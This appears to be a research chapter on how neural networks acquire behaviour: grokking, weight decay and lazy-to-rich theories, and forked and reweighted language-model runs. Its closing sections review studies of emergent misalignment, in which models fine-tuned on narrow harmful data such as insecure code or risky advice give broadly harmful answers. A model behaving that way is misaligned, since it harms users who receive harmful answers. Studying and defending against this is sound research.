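Singh and colleagues' transformers began with a general strategy and later relied on memorised labels. In grokking, the order is reversed, and a network memorises its training examples first and learns to answer new ones much later. Researchers have worked out the circuit that produces the answers to new examples. They have also explained the delay without referring to circuits, using quantities such as the size of the starting weights and the strength of weight decay. Some of these explanations predict different results for the same experiment.

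### Memorising first and generalising much later

In modular addition, a network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number $p$. With $p = 113$, 60 + 70 gives 17. There are $113^2 = 12{,}769$ pairs of inputs, and researchers train on some of them and test on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 61 comes after 60. A memorised table and a rule for addition both fit the training pairs, but only the rule works on the test pairs. This is a milder test than the bracket task, because the test pairs are a random sample of the same table.

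Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the phenomenon in *Grokking*. In their best-known run, they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was almost perfect in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on unseen pairs barely improved before 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to catch up.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. In a task about combining permutations, with 25–30% of the table in training, removing another 1% of the data made the median delay 40–50% longer. At that rate, removing 5% makes the delay five to eight times as long. With larger training sets, the two accuracy curves rose almost together.

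### The circuit that adds by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs for $p = 113$, with strong weight decay. It memorised them quickly and generalised after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set). The researchers then examined the weights to find out how the network added.

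It was treating numbers as angles. For a frequency $k$, the network represents the number $a$ by the sine and cosine of $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The attention and MLP layers combine the two inputs using the school identity

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\,\cos y - \sin x\,\sin y,$$

with $x = w_k a$ and $y = w_k b$, and the matching one for sines. The output layer then gives each possible answer $c$ a score that is approximately

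$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight on each frequency. When $c$ is the right answer, every cosine in the sum equals 1.

The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would separate the answers poorly. An answer that is wrong by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998 at frequency 14, almost the same as the right answer's 1, but −0.99 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and this wrong one would score about 1.4.

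The formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores, but a good fit doesn't prove that the network depends on these frequencies. To test whether it does, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while removing every frequency except these five lowered it by 70%. They also identified ten directions in the MLP's activity that carry the sines and cosines. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

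#### Measuring progress before the jump

Once the researchers knew the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures, which are quantities that change fairly smoothly before a sudden change in behaviour and are causally linked to it. The restricted loss is the loss after removing all but the five key frequencies from the output scores. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only those five. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five should hardly affect them.

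| Phase | Epochs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fell, while restricted loss stayed high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while ordinary training and test loss stayed flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | The weights shrank sharply and test loss suddenly dropped |

During circuit formation, the network increasingly used trigonometry to answer pairs it had already memorised. Test accuracy jumped later, as the remains of the memorised solution disappeared. By then, the trigonometric circuit had been growing for thousands of epochs.

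These measures can't forecast grokking in a new network, because a researcher needs the finished network to know which frequencies to keep. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict when the jump will happen. The circuit also doesn't explain why training replaced a memorised solution that already fitted the data. The researchers looked to weight decay, a training setting, for an explanation. The sum of squared weights fell during both later phases, weaker weight decay delayed grokking, and networks trained without weight decay or another form of regularisation didn't grok.

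### Why training would replace one circuit with another

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, built a theory of grokking around weight decay. Under cross-entropy loss, a network that already gives the right answers can lower its loss further by raising their scores, which usually takes larger weights. Weight decay shrinks the weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores from small weights. When two circuits both fit the data, the balance of these pressures strengthens the more efficient one.

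Grokking then needs a generalising circuit that is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. To check that these conditions are enough, the researchers simulated two fixed lookup tables, one for each circuit, with adjustable strengths. Test loss fell late when all the conditions held. It never fell when the generalising table was less efficient than the memorising one, and it fell without delay when the two tables were equally quick to learn.

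The theory's most useful predictions concern dataset size. A memorising circuit has to store every additional pair, whereas a circuit that adds needs no change. Suppose that, for a given level of confidence, memorising requires a squared weight norm (the sum of the squared weights) of 0.5 per training pair, and adding requires 600 in total. These are made-up numbers for illustration:

| Training pairs | Squared norm to memorise | Squared norm to add | More efficient circuit |
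|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 600 | memorising |
| 1,200 | 600 | 600 | equal |
| 3,000 | 1,500 | 600 | adding |

The critical dataset size here is 1,200 pairs. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ multiplies both penalties by $\lambda/2$, so changing $\lambda$ doesn't change the critical size, as long as $\lambda$ isn't zero.

Varma and colleagues tested the assumption about norms by training some networks on random labels, which they could only memorise, and others on enough data that they used almost only the trigonometric circuit. To produce the same output scores, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, but the trigonometric networks did not. The size of the weights needed varied a lot between seeds for both kinds, and some memorising networks needed smaller weights than the trigonometric ones.

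#### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If efficiency decides which circuit survives, a network that has learned to add should go back to memorising when it continues training on too few pairs. The researchers called this ungrokking and tested for it by training networks on the full dataset, then continuing on subsets of different sizes. Below a certain subset size, final test accuracy dropped sharply to near zero, and this threshold was the same for a range of weight-decay strengths. This differs from the forgetting that often occurs when networks are trained on new tasks, because the researchers had only removed examples.

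This is impressive evidence, because the theory predicted both the reversal and its independence from the strength of weight decay before anyone had reported them. The evidence for semi-grokking, a late rise to only middling accuracy, is weaker. The theory allows it near the critical size but doesn't require it. The researchers trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the critical size, and at least six semi-grokked, one of them reaching 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully, so some of the six might have done the same with more training.

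The theory may not extend easily to other cases. Varma and colleagues suggest that efficiency also explains why weight decay can preserve in-context learning. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, however, weight decay on the attention part makes in-context learning fade. The effect of weight decay seems to depend on which weights the general strategy uses.

### Explanations that mention no circuit

#### The size of the weights

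In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attributed the delay in generalisation to the overall norm of the weights, $w$. They held the norm fixed during training, found the lowest training loss at each value, and measured the test loss there. Above a certain norm $w_c$, training loss was close to zero but test loss rose. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data without generalising.

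If weight decay of strength $\gamma$ is then the only thing still changing the weights, the norm shrinks as $w(t) = w_0 e^{-\gamma t}$ from its starting value $w_0$. It reaches $w_c$ after

$$t = \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{w_0}{w_c}.$$

Halving the weight decay doubles the delay, and a network that starts at or below $w_c$ should have no delay. Liu and colleagues confirmed the inverse relation between the delay and weight decay in Nanda and colleagues' transformer over roughly two orders of magnitude. Some seeds consistently took longer than others, but each followed the relation. When they instead held the weights at a small constant norm, training and test accuracy rose together and the delay almost vanished.

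Liu and colleagues also produced grokking where it doesn't normally occur. With only 1,000 MNIST digits and starting weights several times the usual size, a network fitted the images quickly and generalised much later. With very weak weight decay, though, it generalised sooner than the formula predicts, and a network trained to predict properties of molecules grokked with no weight decay at all. They attribute this to implicit regularisation, a tendency of training to favour some solutions even without a penalty.

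#### An early preference and a late one

The norm can't be the whole explanation. In many networks, called homogeneous, multiplying every weight by $c > 0$ multiplies the output by $c^L$ for some fixed $L$, which leaves the highest-scoring answer unchanged. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* that such networks can therefore represent the same classifiers with large weights as with small ones. A full explanation must also cover why training finds different classifiers at different norms.

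Their answer builds on the lazy and rich solutions that different starting scales produce. If the weights start at $\alpha\bar\theta$, with $\alpha$ large, and weight decay $\lambda$ is small, then early in training

$$\theta(t) \approx \alpha e^{-\lambda t}\,\bar\theta.$$

While the factor $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$ is large, the weights shrink but hardly change direction. A tiny change in direction is enough to fit the data, so the network behaves like a lazy one. The factor falls to 1 at $t = (\log\alpha)/\lambda$. After that, fitting the data requires a larger change in direction, and weight decay moves the network towards solutions with the smallest norm for the same fit. With $\alpha = 100$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$, the switch comes at $t \approx 46{,}000$.

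Lyu and colleagues proved that the switch is sharp. For any fixed fraction $c$, however small, and a large enough $\alpha$, the network is still lazy at $(1-c)(\log\alpha)/\lambda$ and has left the lazy solution by $(1+c)(\log\alpha)/\lambda$. The proof assumes gradient flow and smooth activation functions, so it doesn't cover ReLU networks. In experiments with ReLU networks on modular addition, larger starting weights and weaker weight decay both delayed the jump. Weight decay above a small threshold eventually ruined training accuracy as well.

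This theory explains why a network changes solution during training, but whether the later solution is better depends on the task. In a diagonal linear network, late training favours rules that use few features. When the true rule used three features, the network grokked. On data chosen to suit the early, lazy solution, test accuracy started out perfect and later collapsed, an effect called "misgrokking".

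#### From lazy to rich training

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argued that neither weight decay nor a shrinking norm is necessary. On their account, a network first fits the data as well as it can with its initial features and learns better ones later. Their simplest example is

$$f(x) = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(w_i\cdot x + \frac{\epsilon}{2}(w_i\cdot x)^2\right),$$

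which has to learn a purely quadratic function of $D$ inputs. The output scale $\alpha$ controls how lazy training is, since a larger $\alpha$ lets small changes in the weights produce large changes in the output. The other setting, $\epsilon$, controls how well the initial features suit the task.

A fully lazy network needs on the order of $D^2/(2\epsilon)$ examples to generalise, but one that learns features needs only about $D$. With $D = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the lazy network needs roughly 10,000 examples and the other roughly 100. A network with 1,000 examples can therefore generalise only by learning features, and if it starts out lazy, it will generalise late. Kumar and colleagues observed this delay under plain gradient descent without weight decay, and the weight norm rose throughout. Poorer initial features also led to a lower final test loss, because the network had to learn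 better ones.

Kumar and colleagues also changed the labels while keeping the inputs the same. When the labels followed the pattern that the initial features captured best, the network generalised immediately. With the 70th-best pattern it grokked, and with the 100th it never generalised. This is a clean test of whether the match between features and labels affects how the network generalises. A researcher can calculate that match before training begins, without looking for a circuit. However, it doesn't predict exactly when the network will generalise, and Kumar and colleagues have no precise formula for the training time or number of examples that grokking requires.

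### Comparing the predictions

| Change | Varma and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Lyu and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger starting weights | no general prediction | longer delay | longer delay | longer delay |
| Weaker weight decay | slower switch, same critical dataset size | longer delay | longer delay | no definite prediction |
| No weight decay | needs another pressure towards efficient circuits | needs another pressure towards smaller weights | outside the theorem | grokking still possible |
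| Too little data | memorises, even after grokking | does not generalise | depends on which solution has the smallest norm | does not generalise |
| Larger output scale | no prediction | no direct prediction | longer delay if the network is homogeneous | longer delay |

The theories of Liu and Lyu both predict a delay equal to the logarithm of the starting scale, divided by the weight decay, so experiments on timing do little to distinguish them. The theories differ on what happens when the delay ends.

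Output scale seems to matter more. Kumar and colleagues made grokking nearly vanish in Nanda and colleagues' transformer by multiplying its output by 0.15. They did the same in MNIST networks without altering the starting norm, so the starting norm can't be the only cause. But in a homogeneous network, scaling the output is equivalent to scaling the weights and adjusting the learning rate, so someone who favours the norm explanation could restate it in terms of a rescaled norm. Lyu and colleagues' theory already implies the same effect.

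#### Grokking without weight decay

The theories conflict most clearly over weight decay. The famous division run by Power and colleagues used none, according to their appendix, although *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes weight decay as essential in their experiments. Power and colleagues found that it more than halved the data needed in another task. Kumar and colleagues also saw grokking without weight decay in modular addition, for $p = 23$ with 90% of the pairs in training. Lyu and colleagues' networks eventually generalised without it too, but gradually.

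Nanda and colleagues' networks didn't grok without weight decay. The two results are compatible because the experiments differed in optimiser, loss, architecture and the share of the data used for training. In Woodward's terms, weight decay is a difference-maker for grokking in some background circumstances and isn't needed in others. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes weight decay as triggering or speeding up the move from lazy to rich training.

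Varma and colleagues concede that grokking without weight decay makes their explanation incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent itself favours efficient circuits, which adds to the effect of weight decay. The rising norms that Kumar and colleagues observed are some evidence against this suggestion. The two may still be compatible, because efficiency compares norms at equal output scores, so the total norm can rise if the scores rise too. This is more plausible for cross-entropy than for the squared error that Kumar and colleagues used, which ties the outputs to fixed targets. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reviews such counterexamples and concludes that a falling norm is neither necessary for grokking nor a reliable sign of it.

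#### Going back to memorisation

Ungrokking is harder for the lazy-to-rich theory to explain. A network that has learned to add already has good features that still fit the smaller dataset, and Kumar and colleagues give no reason why it would lose them. Lyu and colleagues' theory could accommodate the reversal, since removing examples can change which solution has the smallest norm. But only Varma and colleagues predicted that there would be a threshold and that it wouldn't depend on the strength of weight decay.

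This prediction relied little on knowledge of the circuit. Varma and colleagues needed to know that the memorising solution requires a larger parameter norm as the dataset grows and the generalising solution doesn't, which follows from what memorising and generalising mean. Knowing the trigonometric circuit helped them check that a network was using almost nothing else.

### Recent tests and limits

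*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tests more directly how weight decay works. Once a network fits its training data, its weights can still change slightly in many directions without changing the training outputs. Weight decay should shrink the weights along these directions unless the learning rule keeps restoring them. Networks trained on modular addition grokked with ordinary backpropagation. They also grokked when the learning rule included an extra component, orthogonal to the usual signal, that faded or kept changing. When this component stayed fixed, the networks fitted the training pairs, but their test accuracy remained near zero for all 15,000 epochs.

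Across nine configurations with three seeds each, the amount of weight left in those directions separated the runs that generalised from those that did not, without overlap. This supports the weight-decay explanation in networks that have weight decay, and suggests that total norm is too coarse a measure. The runs that failed might still have generalised later. The learning rule also affected the circuit. Among networks that generalised, some could lose 23 neurons before test accuracy fell to 90%, while others could lose 61.

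*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) used 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23 to map the effects of weight decay and learning rate. Some runs grokked, some only memorised, some fitted the data and then lost the fit, and some never fitted it. One run with weight decay of about 0.00003 memorised, one with 0.00012 grokked and one with 0.0012 lost its fit, though their learning rates also differed. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes a similar range of weight decay for grokking in experiments by Manir and Rupa. More weight decay therefore brings earlier generalisation only within a range that depends on other settings.

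None of the theories covers everything that researchers call grokking. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, which has no hidden features to learn and no competing circuits. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) lists late generalisation with fixed features among the known mechanisms, alongside cases in which features keep changing while training loss barely moves. A late jump in test accuracy may have several causes. If so, evidence for one theory in modular addition is only weak evidence about the cause elsewhere.

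The long delay itself is probably uncommon in large models. It requires a dataset small enough to memorise but large enough to reveal the rule, and Kumar and colleagues note that it can't occur with unlimited data, because training and test loss then fall together. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) treats grokking as a special case of poor initialisation, which researchers can avoid by shrinking the starting weights or enlarging the targets. Liu and colleagues had seen no clear grokking in large language models when they wrote, and suggested that pre-training might prevent it by supplying good representations. Fine-tuning on a small dataset comes closer to meeting the conditions for grokking, since the network can memorise the data and may stay nearly lazy, but the network starts from features that pre-training has already shaped.

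## Evidence from language models: repeated runs, changed data and fine-tuning

Researchers mapped grokking in small addition networks with thousands of training runs. Language models take far more compute to train, so the evidence about how they acquire their behaviour rests on fewer runs and often on weaker experimental designs. Comparing finished runs shows what usually happens and when, but rarely why. Splitting one run into several continuations that differ in a single factor can show whether that factor matters from that point on. Retraining on altered data tests whether the data made the difference from the start. Fine-tuning takes little enough compute to repeat on models with tens of billions of weights, and it closely parallels the choice between counting and nesting.

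### What recurs when a run is repeated

Pythia is a public suite of language models with checkpoints from throughout training. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained the five smallest sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine new seeds each, making ten runs per size including the originals. Each run covered about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 143,000 steps and produced 154 checkpoints.

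At each size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, but the individual answers varied much more. The researchers compared each run's answers with those of the original run using Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If a test has four options and the models use them equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means agreement on 62.5% of the questions. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. The early peak may only mean that all the models began with the same wrong default answers.

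A model's average score is therefore much more stable than its answer to a particular question. Some of the disagreement probably comes from questions that are too hard for such small models, where a slight preference decides the answer. The questions were not chosen to distinguish between rival rules, so the results can't show whether language models fall into clusters as the bracket networks did.

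The timing of learning was also consistent. Models of every size began to give non-random answers around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Between steps 100 and 1,000 they started to learn grammatical gender agreement and, at the same time, shifted sharply towards words for men. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a finer-grained study in which Chang and colleagues tracked the loss on a million held-out tokens across five training runs. The models learned frequent tokens earlier, and sudden changes in the loss on individual tokens occurred at consistent points across runs. This fits the solvable models, in which networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first. But the study did not vary token frequency, so some other property of frequent tokens could be responsible.

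Such consistency makes causes harder to find. Step 1,000 is close to the point where Olsson and colleagues had found that induction heads form and in-context learning appears. The heads may produce the new ability, but if both appear at the same time in every run, anything else that happens then could equally be the cause. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to intervene in training to find out. Their seeds also changed both the initial weights and the way the documents were cut into training sequences, so differences between runs can't be traced to either one.

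In two of the ten runs with 410 million weights, the loss spiked and the final accuracy was unusually low. To look for early signs of these failures, the researchers computed statistics of the weights at every checkpoint, such as their overall size and spread, and fitted a statistical model that sorted the checkpoints into five states. Stable runs passed through the states in a fixed order. The two failing runs skipped one state and later returned to an earlier one, and they departed from the usual order long before their accuracy dropped.

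The evidence that failure can be forecast from the trajectory is thin. The number of checkpoints in each state accounted for 99% of the variation in final performance at this size, but for between 3% and 75% at the other four sizes, where no run failed. With ten runs and five states, the close fit mostly reflects the difference between two failures and eight ordinary runs. Predictions from only the early part of training failed, and the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps for a reliable one.

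### Splitting one run into several

In a forked run, researchers start several continuations from the same checkpoint and change one factor between them. Everything before the fork is identical, so later differences must come from that factor or from uncontrolled randomness. Researchers can also fork at different points in training to find out when a factor stops mattering.

The one-weight network $f(x) = w^x$ shows how this works. Suppose a run has reached $w = 0.1$ and we subtract 0.2 from the weight in a copy. The original goes on to 1, while the copy starts from −0.1 and goes to −1. If we wait until $w = 0.9$ to make the same change, the copy starts from 0.7 and still ends at 1. At some point between $w = 0.1$ and $w = 0.9$, subtracting 0.2 stopped changing the outcome.

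To tell whether two continuations ended in the same region, researchers can look for the kind of barrier that Kwok and colleagues found between their diverging networks. For final weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, its height is the greatest amount by which the loss on the straight line between them exceeds a straight-line average of the losses at its ends:

$$\max_{0 \le s \le 1} \Big[ \mathcal{L}\big((1-s)\theta_A + s\,\theta_B\big) - (1-s)\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_A) - s\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_B) \Big].$$

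If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks are linearly mode connected. In the one-weight example, the line from −1 to 1 passes through $w = 0$, where the loss is 0.25, so the barrier is 0.25.

Frankle and colleagues applied this test to image classifiers in 2020. They copied networks at different points in training and continued training the copies with batches in different orders. According to Barez and colleagues, copies made early in training could end in separate low-loss regions, while copies made later tended to end in the same one. This agrees with what Kwok and colleagues found when they slightly changed individual weights.

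It may still affect what the network does on new kinds of input. The test uses a loss on familiar data, and in the bracket task, networks that count and networks that check nesting both have almost no loss on such data. A low barrier between two networks wouldn't show that they treat `))((` alike, so researchers would have to test that directly. (Some researchers do take a barrier as a sign that two networks work differently inside.)

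Experiments can also change the data. Achille and colleagues found that degrading the training data early in training left permanent deficits, but the same degradation later did not. Comparing a complete run on good data with one on bad data would show that data quality matters, but not when it matters. For language models, such experiments require a checkpoint from the right point in training, so outside researchers can only fork runs whose checkpoints are public.

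### Changing what a model trains on

Researchers have linked abrupt changes in language models' behaviour to the formation of particular attention heads, including induction heads and heads that follow the syntax of a sentence. They can test whether the heads cause these changes by preventing the heads from forming. Chen and others did this in 2024 by suppressing syntactic attention in a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words. Wang and Murfet instead changed how much each part of the training text counted during training.

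Wang and Murfet targeted the induction circuit. Once a text has contained "the cat", an induction head helps predict "cat" after a later "the". In their two-layer models, some heads in the first layer attend to the previous token, and the induction heads in the second layer use that information. The models had 3 million weights, eight heads per layer and no MLPs.

The researchers computed the susceptibility of every head to every token, using the same theory as in their bracket experiment. They then reduced each token's 16 values to one score, $z$, which was strongly negative for tokens that complete a repeated pair. During retraining, they multiplied the loss on each token by a weight that depended on this score:

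$$m(z) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } z < -2 \\ 1 + (1-a)\,z/2 & \text{if } -2 \le z \le 0 \\ 1 & \text{if } z > 0. \end{cases}$$

With $a = 4$, for example, a token that scores −3 counts four times as much as usual and one that scores −1 counts 2.5 times as much. With $a = 0$, the model gets no training signal from the tokens with the lowest scores. The researchers trained four models with different seeds for each value of $a$ (0, 1, 2 and 4).

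With $a = 0$, induction heads hardly formed. With $a = 2$ and $a = 4$, they formed earlier than usual and matched repeated text more strongly. The unmodified models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with $a = 4$ often had three. The effect grew with the size of the change and held across seeds, which is good evidence that the amount of training signal from repeated text affects whether and when the circuit forms.

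As in the bracket experiment, the contribution of the susceptibilities is less clear, since a simple rule that reweighted every repeated pair of tokens might have worked just as well. The score also contrasts repeated text with word endings, so the intervention changed more than one thing. With $a = 0$, the heads' susceptibilities to word parts, numbers and opening brackets also shifted.

Two of their other experiments did use simple rules. In one, they replaced every run of spaces in the training text with a single space. The original model had represented spaces by how many other spaces came before them, and this arrangement broke down after the change. In the other, they replaced half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50, and a similar arrangement appeared for brackets. Both results concern internal organisation, and the researchers say its connection to behaviour needs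 further study.

All these interventions changed what the model was rewarded for predicting. In the bracket experiment, the added strings were compatible with both rules, so the data influenced which of two equally well-fitting solutions the model learned. In the induction experiment, however, a model without induction heads fits the original text worse than one with them. The induction experiment therefore shows that data can control the development of a circuit in a language model, which is less surprising than if data controlled how a model generalises to new cases.

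#### Filtering the data of a larger model

Controlled changes to the training data would give the strongest evidence about what a model's abilities depend on, but Barez and colleagues note that researchers seldom make them at a realistic scale because of the cost. The main exception they cite is a study by O'Brien and colleagues, who trained three models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each and filtered the data differently for each model. Filtering could remove knowledge that the researchers used as a proxy for the ability to cause biological harm.

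Training compute grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens. By that measure, each of these runs took about as much compute as 31 runs of the largest model in *PolyPythias*, which explains why there was only one model for each version of the data. Having only one model may not matter much for average performance, because accuracy usually varies little between seeds. It would matter more for a behaviour that differs from seed to seed, such as the choice between counting and nesting.

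The filtering result is causal, and it holds at a scale closer to practice than any other result in this area. But it provides little evidence about competing solutions. A model can't easily learn facts that are missing from its data, whatever path training takes, so we can explain why filtering worked with almost no reference to training dynamics.

### Fine-tuning: a narrow lesson with a broad effect

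Researchers can fine-tune the same finished model many times, varying the data and the training settings between runs. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples behaves harmfully in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned a model on code with hidden security flaws and the model began to give harmful answers to remarks such as "I am bored".

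A model fine-tuned only on reckless financial advice could learn to give bad advice about money and behave normally otherwise, or it could learn to give harmful answers in general. Both solutions fit the training examples, so only questions on other topics can distinguish them. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) cites earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, who concluded from measures of efficiency and stability that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one.

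In practice, the general solution is a matter of degree. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models trained only on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, respectively. Each model answered 168 prompts about other subjects eight times. The models' answers were misaligned 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, so most were still acceptable.

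#### Does the training schedule affect the outcome?

Zhang and colleagues looked for training settings that would lead to the narrow solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice for about 300 steps, varying the length of the warm-up and how the learning rate changed during training. In some runs the learning rate declined smoothly, in others it declined and then restarted, and in others it rose and fell in cycles.

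A run that fits the financial examples less closely usually causes less harm elsewhere, simply because it has learned less. The researchers therefore looked for pairs of runs in which the one with the lower training loss still behaved better on other questions. The table shows the largest such advantage, in points out of 100, on questions designed to test for harmful answers.

| Number of test questions | Advantage in alignment score | Advantage in harmlessness score |
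|---|---|---|
| 24 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| 50 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| 320 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

The difference between schedules almost disappeared when the test used 320 questions, although some schedules had seemed to lead to a much better solution when it used only 24. The training loss predicted behaviour well across these runs, with a correlation of 0.84 between the loss and the alignment score on the 320 questions. In Woodward's terms, the schedule was close to conditionally irrelevant to behaviour given the training loss.

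All the runs in this test used the same model and dataset and differed only in learning rate. Judging from the solvable models, the scale of the starting weights and the strength of weight decay are more likely than the learning rate to affect which solution a network reaches. So the narrow solution may be unreachable with the learning-rate schedules tested but reachable with other settings.

Other interventions do lead towards it. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) tested several. One penalises the model when its outputs diverge from the original model's. This cut broad misalignment by about 95%, but also made it harder for the model to learn harmless tasks that require a large change in behaviour. Another mixes carefully selected examples of safe behaviour into the training data. This also reduced broad misalignment significantly, and the model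 could still learn both harmless tasks and the narrow harmful behaviour.

The second result shows that a model can learn the narrow solution, but not why ordinary fine-tuning produces the general one, because the added examples directly contradict the general solution. Similarly, adding `))((` to the bracket data with the label "reject" would determine which rule the networks learn without explaining why they tended to learn one rule from the original data.

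#### Is it a general solution at all?

Some experiments have produced misalignment without harmful examples, whereas the explanation based on a choice between two solutions relies on harmful examples pushing the model towards harm in general. Biderman and colleagues fine-tuned models on unusual aesthetic preferences and on scatological ones. On eight general questions, 5.88% and 4.52% of the coherent answers were misaligned, similar to the 4.01% that an earlier study reported for insecure code. Zhang and colleagues used chemistry answers from an online forum and found broad misalignment even with the highest-voted answers.

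One possible explanation is forgetting. Developers train a model to behave safely after it has learned from ordinary text, and any further training on different data may erode that safety training. The model would then drift back towards its earlier behaviour without learning anything new about harm. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this. On individual questions, fine-tuned models' scores correlated with those of the same model before any safety training, but only at about 0.3. Forgetting can't explain everything, since training on the forum's lowest-voted answers caused more misalignment than training on the highest-voted answers to the same questions.

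Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, strongest on prompts that resemble the training data. They recorded the original model's internal activity at the end of each of 822 real user prompts. They defined a prompt's distance from the training data as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between this activity and the average for the training prompts. The fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to prompts closer to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

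This distance is a promising predictor because a researcher can calculate it before fine-tuning starts and without identifying a circuit. The figure of −0.73 somewhat overstates its predictive power. It describes averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which hide much of the variation between individual prompts, and it comes from the layer that worked best for each model. In three of the four datasets, open-ended prompts were also closer to the training data. Such prompts leave more room for a harmful answer, which could explain the relationship in those datasets, but not in the insecure-code dataset, where the researchers found no such pattern.

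Their experiment on format is stronger evidence, because it changes the data. They rewrote the same content in another format, for example by turning a bad answer about blood donation into a function that returns the bad advice. This reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average, measured on the questions from the original study. The format of the examples therefore makes a difference to misalignment, although it has nothing to do with how harmful the examples are.

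The results also suggest that harmful datasets do not all lead to the same general solution. Soligo and colleagues had found that models trained on different datasets changed internally in nearly the same direction. Li, Dai and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice, with an average cosine similarity of 0.77 between the directions in one model, but the average was −0.04 between medical advice and insecure code. When they removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice, misalignment increased. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reached a compatible conclusion from behaviour alone. It measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways.

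There seem to be many ways for a model to extend the same bad advice to new questions, so fine-tuning may not lead to just one narrow solution or one general one. The original model's representations also affect how far the behaviour spreads. Measures of how easy it is to reach a general solution would then depend on the dataset and on the questions used to define that solution.

#### Sudden changes and surface features

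If misalignment appeared suddenly at a particular training step, researchers could look for what changed in the weights then. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested Turner and colleagues' earlier report of such a transition. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion weights, using LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. In its simplest form, the addition to a weight matrix is the product of two vectors, so researchers can follow the whole change closely.

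For a vector $v_t$ at step $t$, they calculated

$$c_t = \cos\big(v_{t+5} - v_t,\; v_{t-5} - v_t\big).$$

The value of $c_t$ is -1 if the vector is moving in a straight line, because the earlier and later positions then lie on opposite sides of the current one, and 1 if the vector turns back on itself. A sudden turn appeared at about step 200 when the model first trained on risky financial advice, but none appeared when the researchers retrained the same model on safe advice and then on risky advice again. Across training as a whole, turns sometimes occurred without a change in behaviour, and behaviour sometimes changed without a turn, so the turns are a poor candidate for the cause of the behavioural changes.

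The repeated retraining also tested whether a model's history affects what it learns next. The apparent effect of history was largely due to answer length. In the initial experiment, about 40 safe examples restored good behaviour, and the model then resisted a second round of risky advice. Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again.

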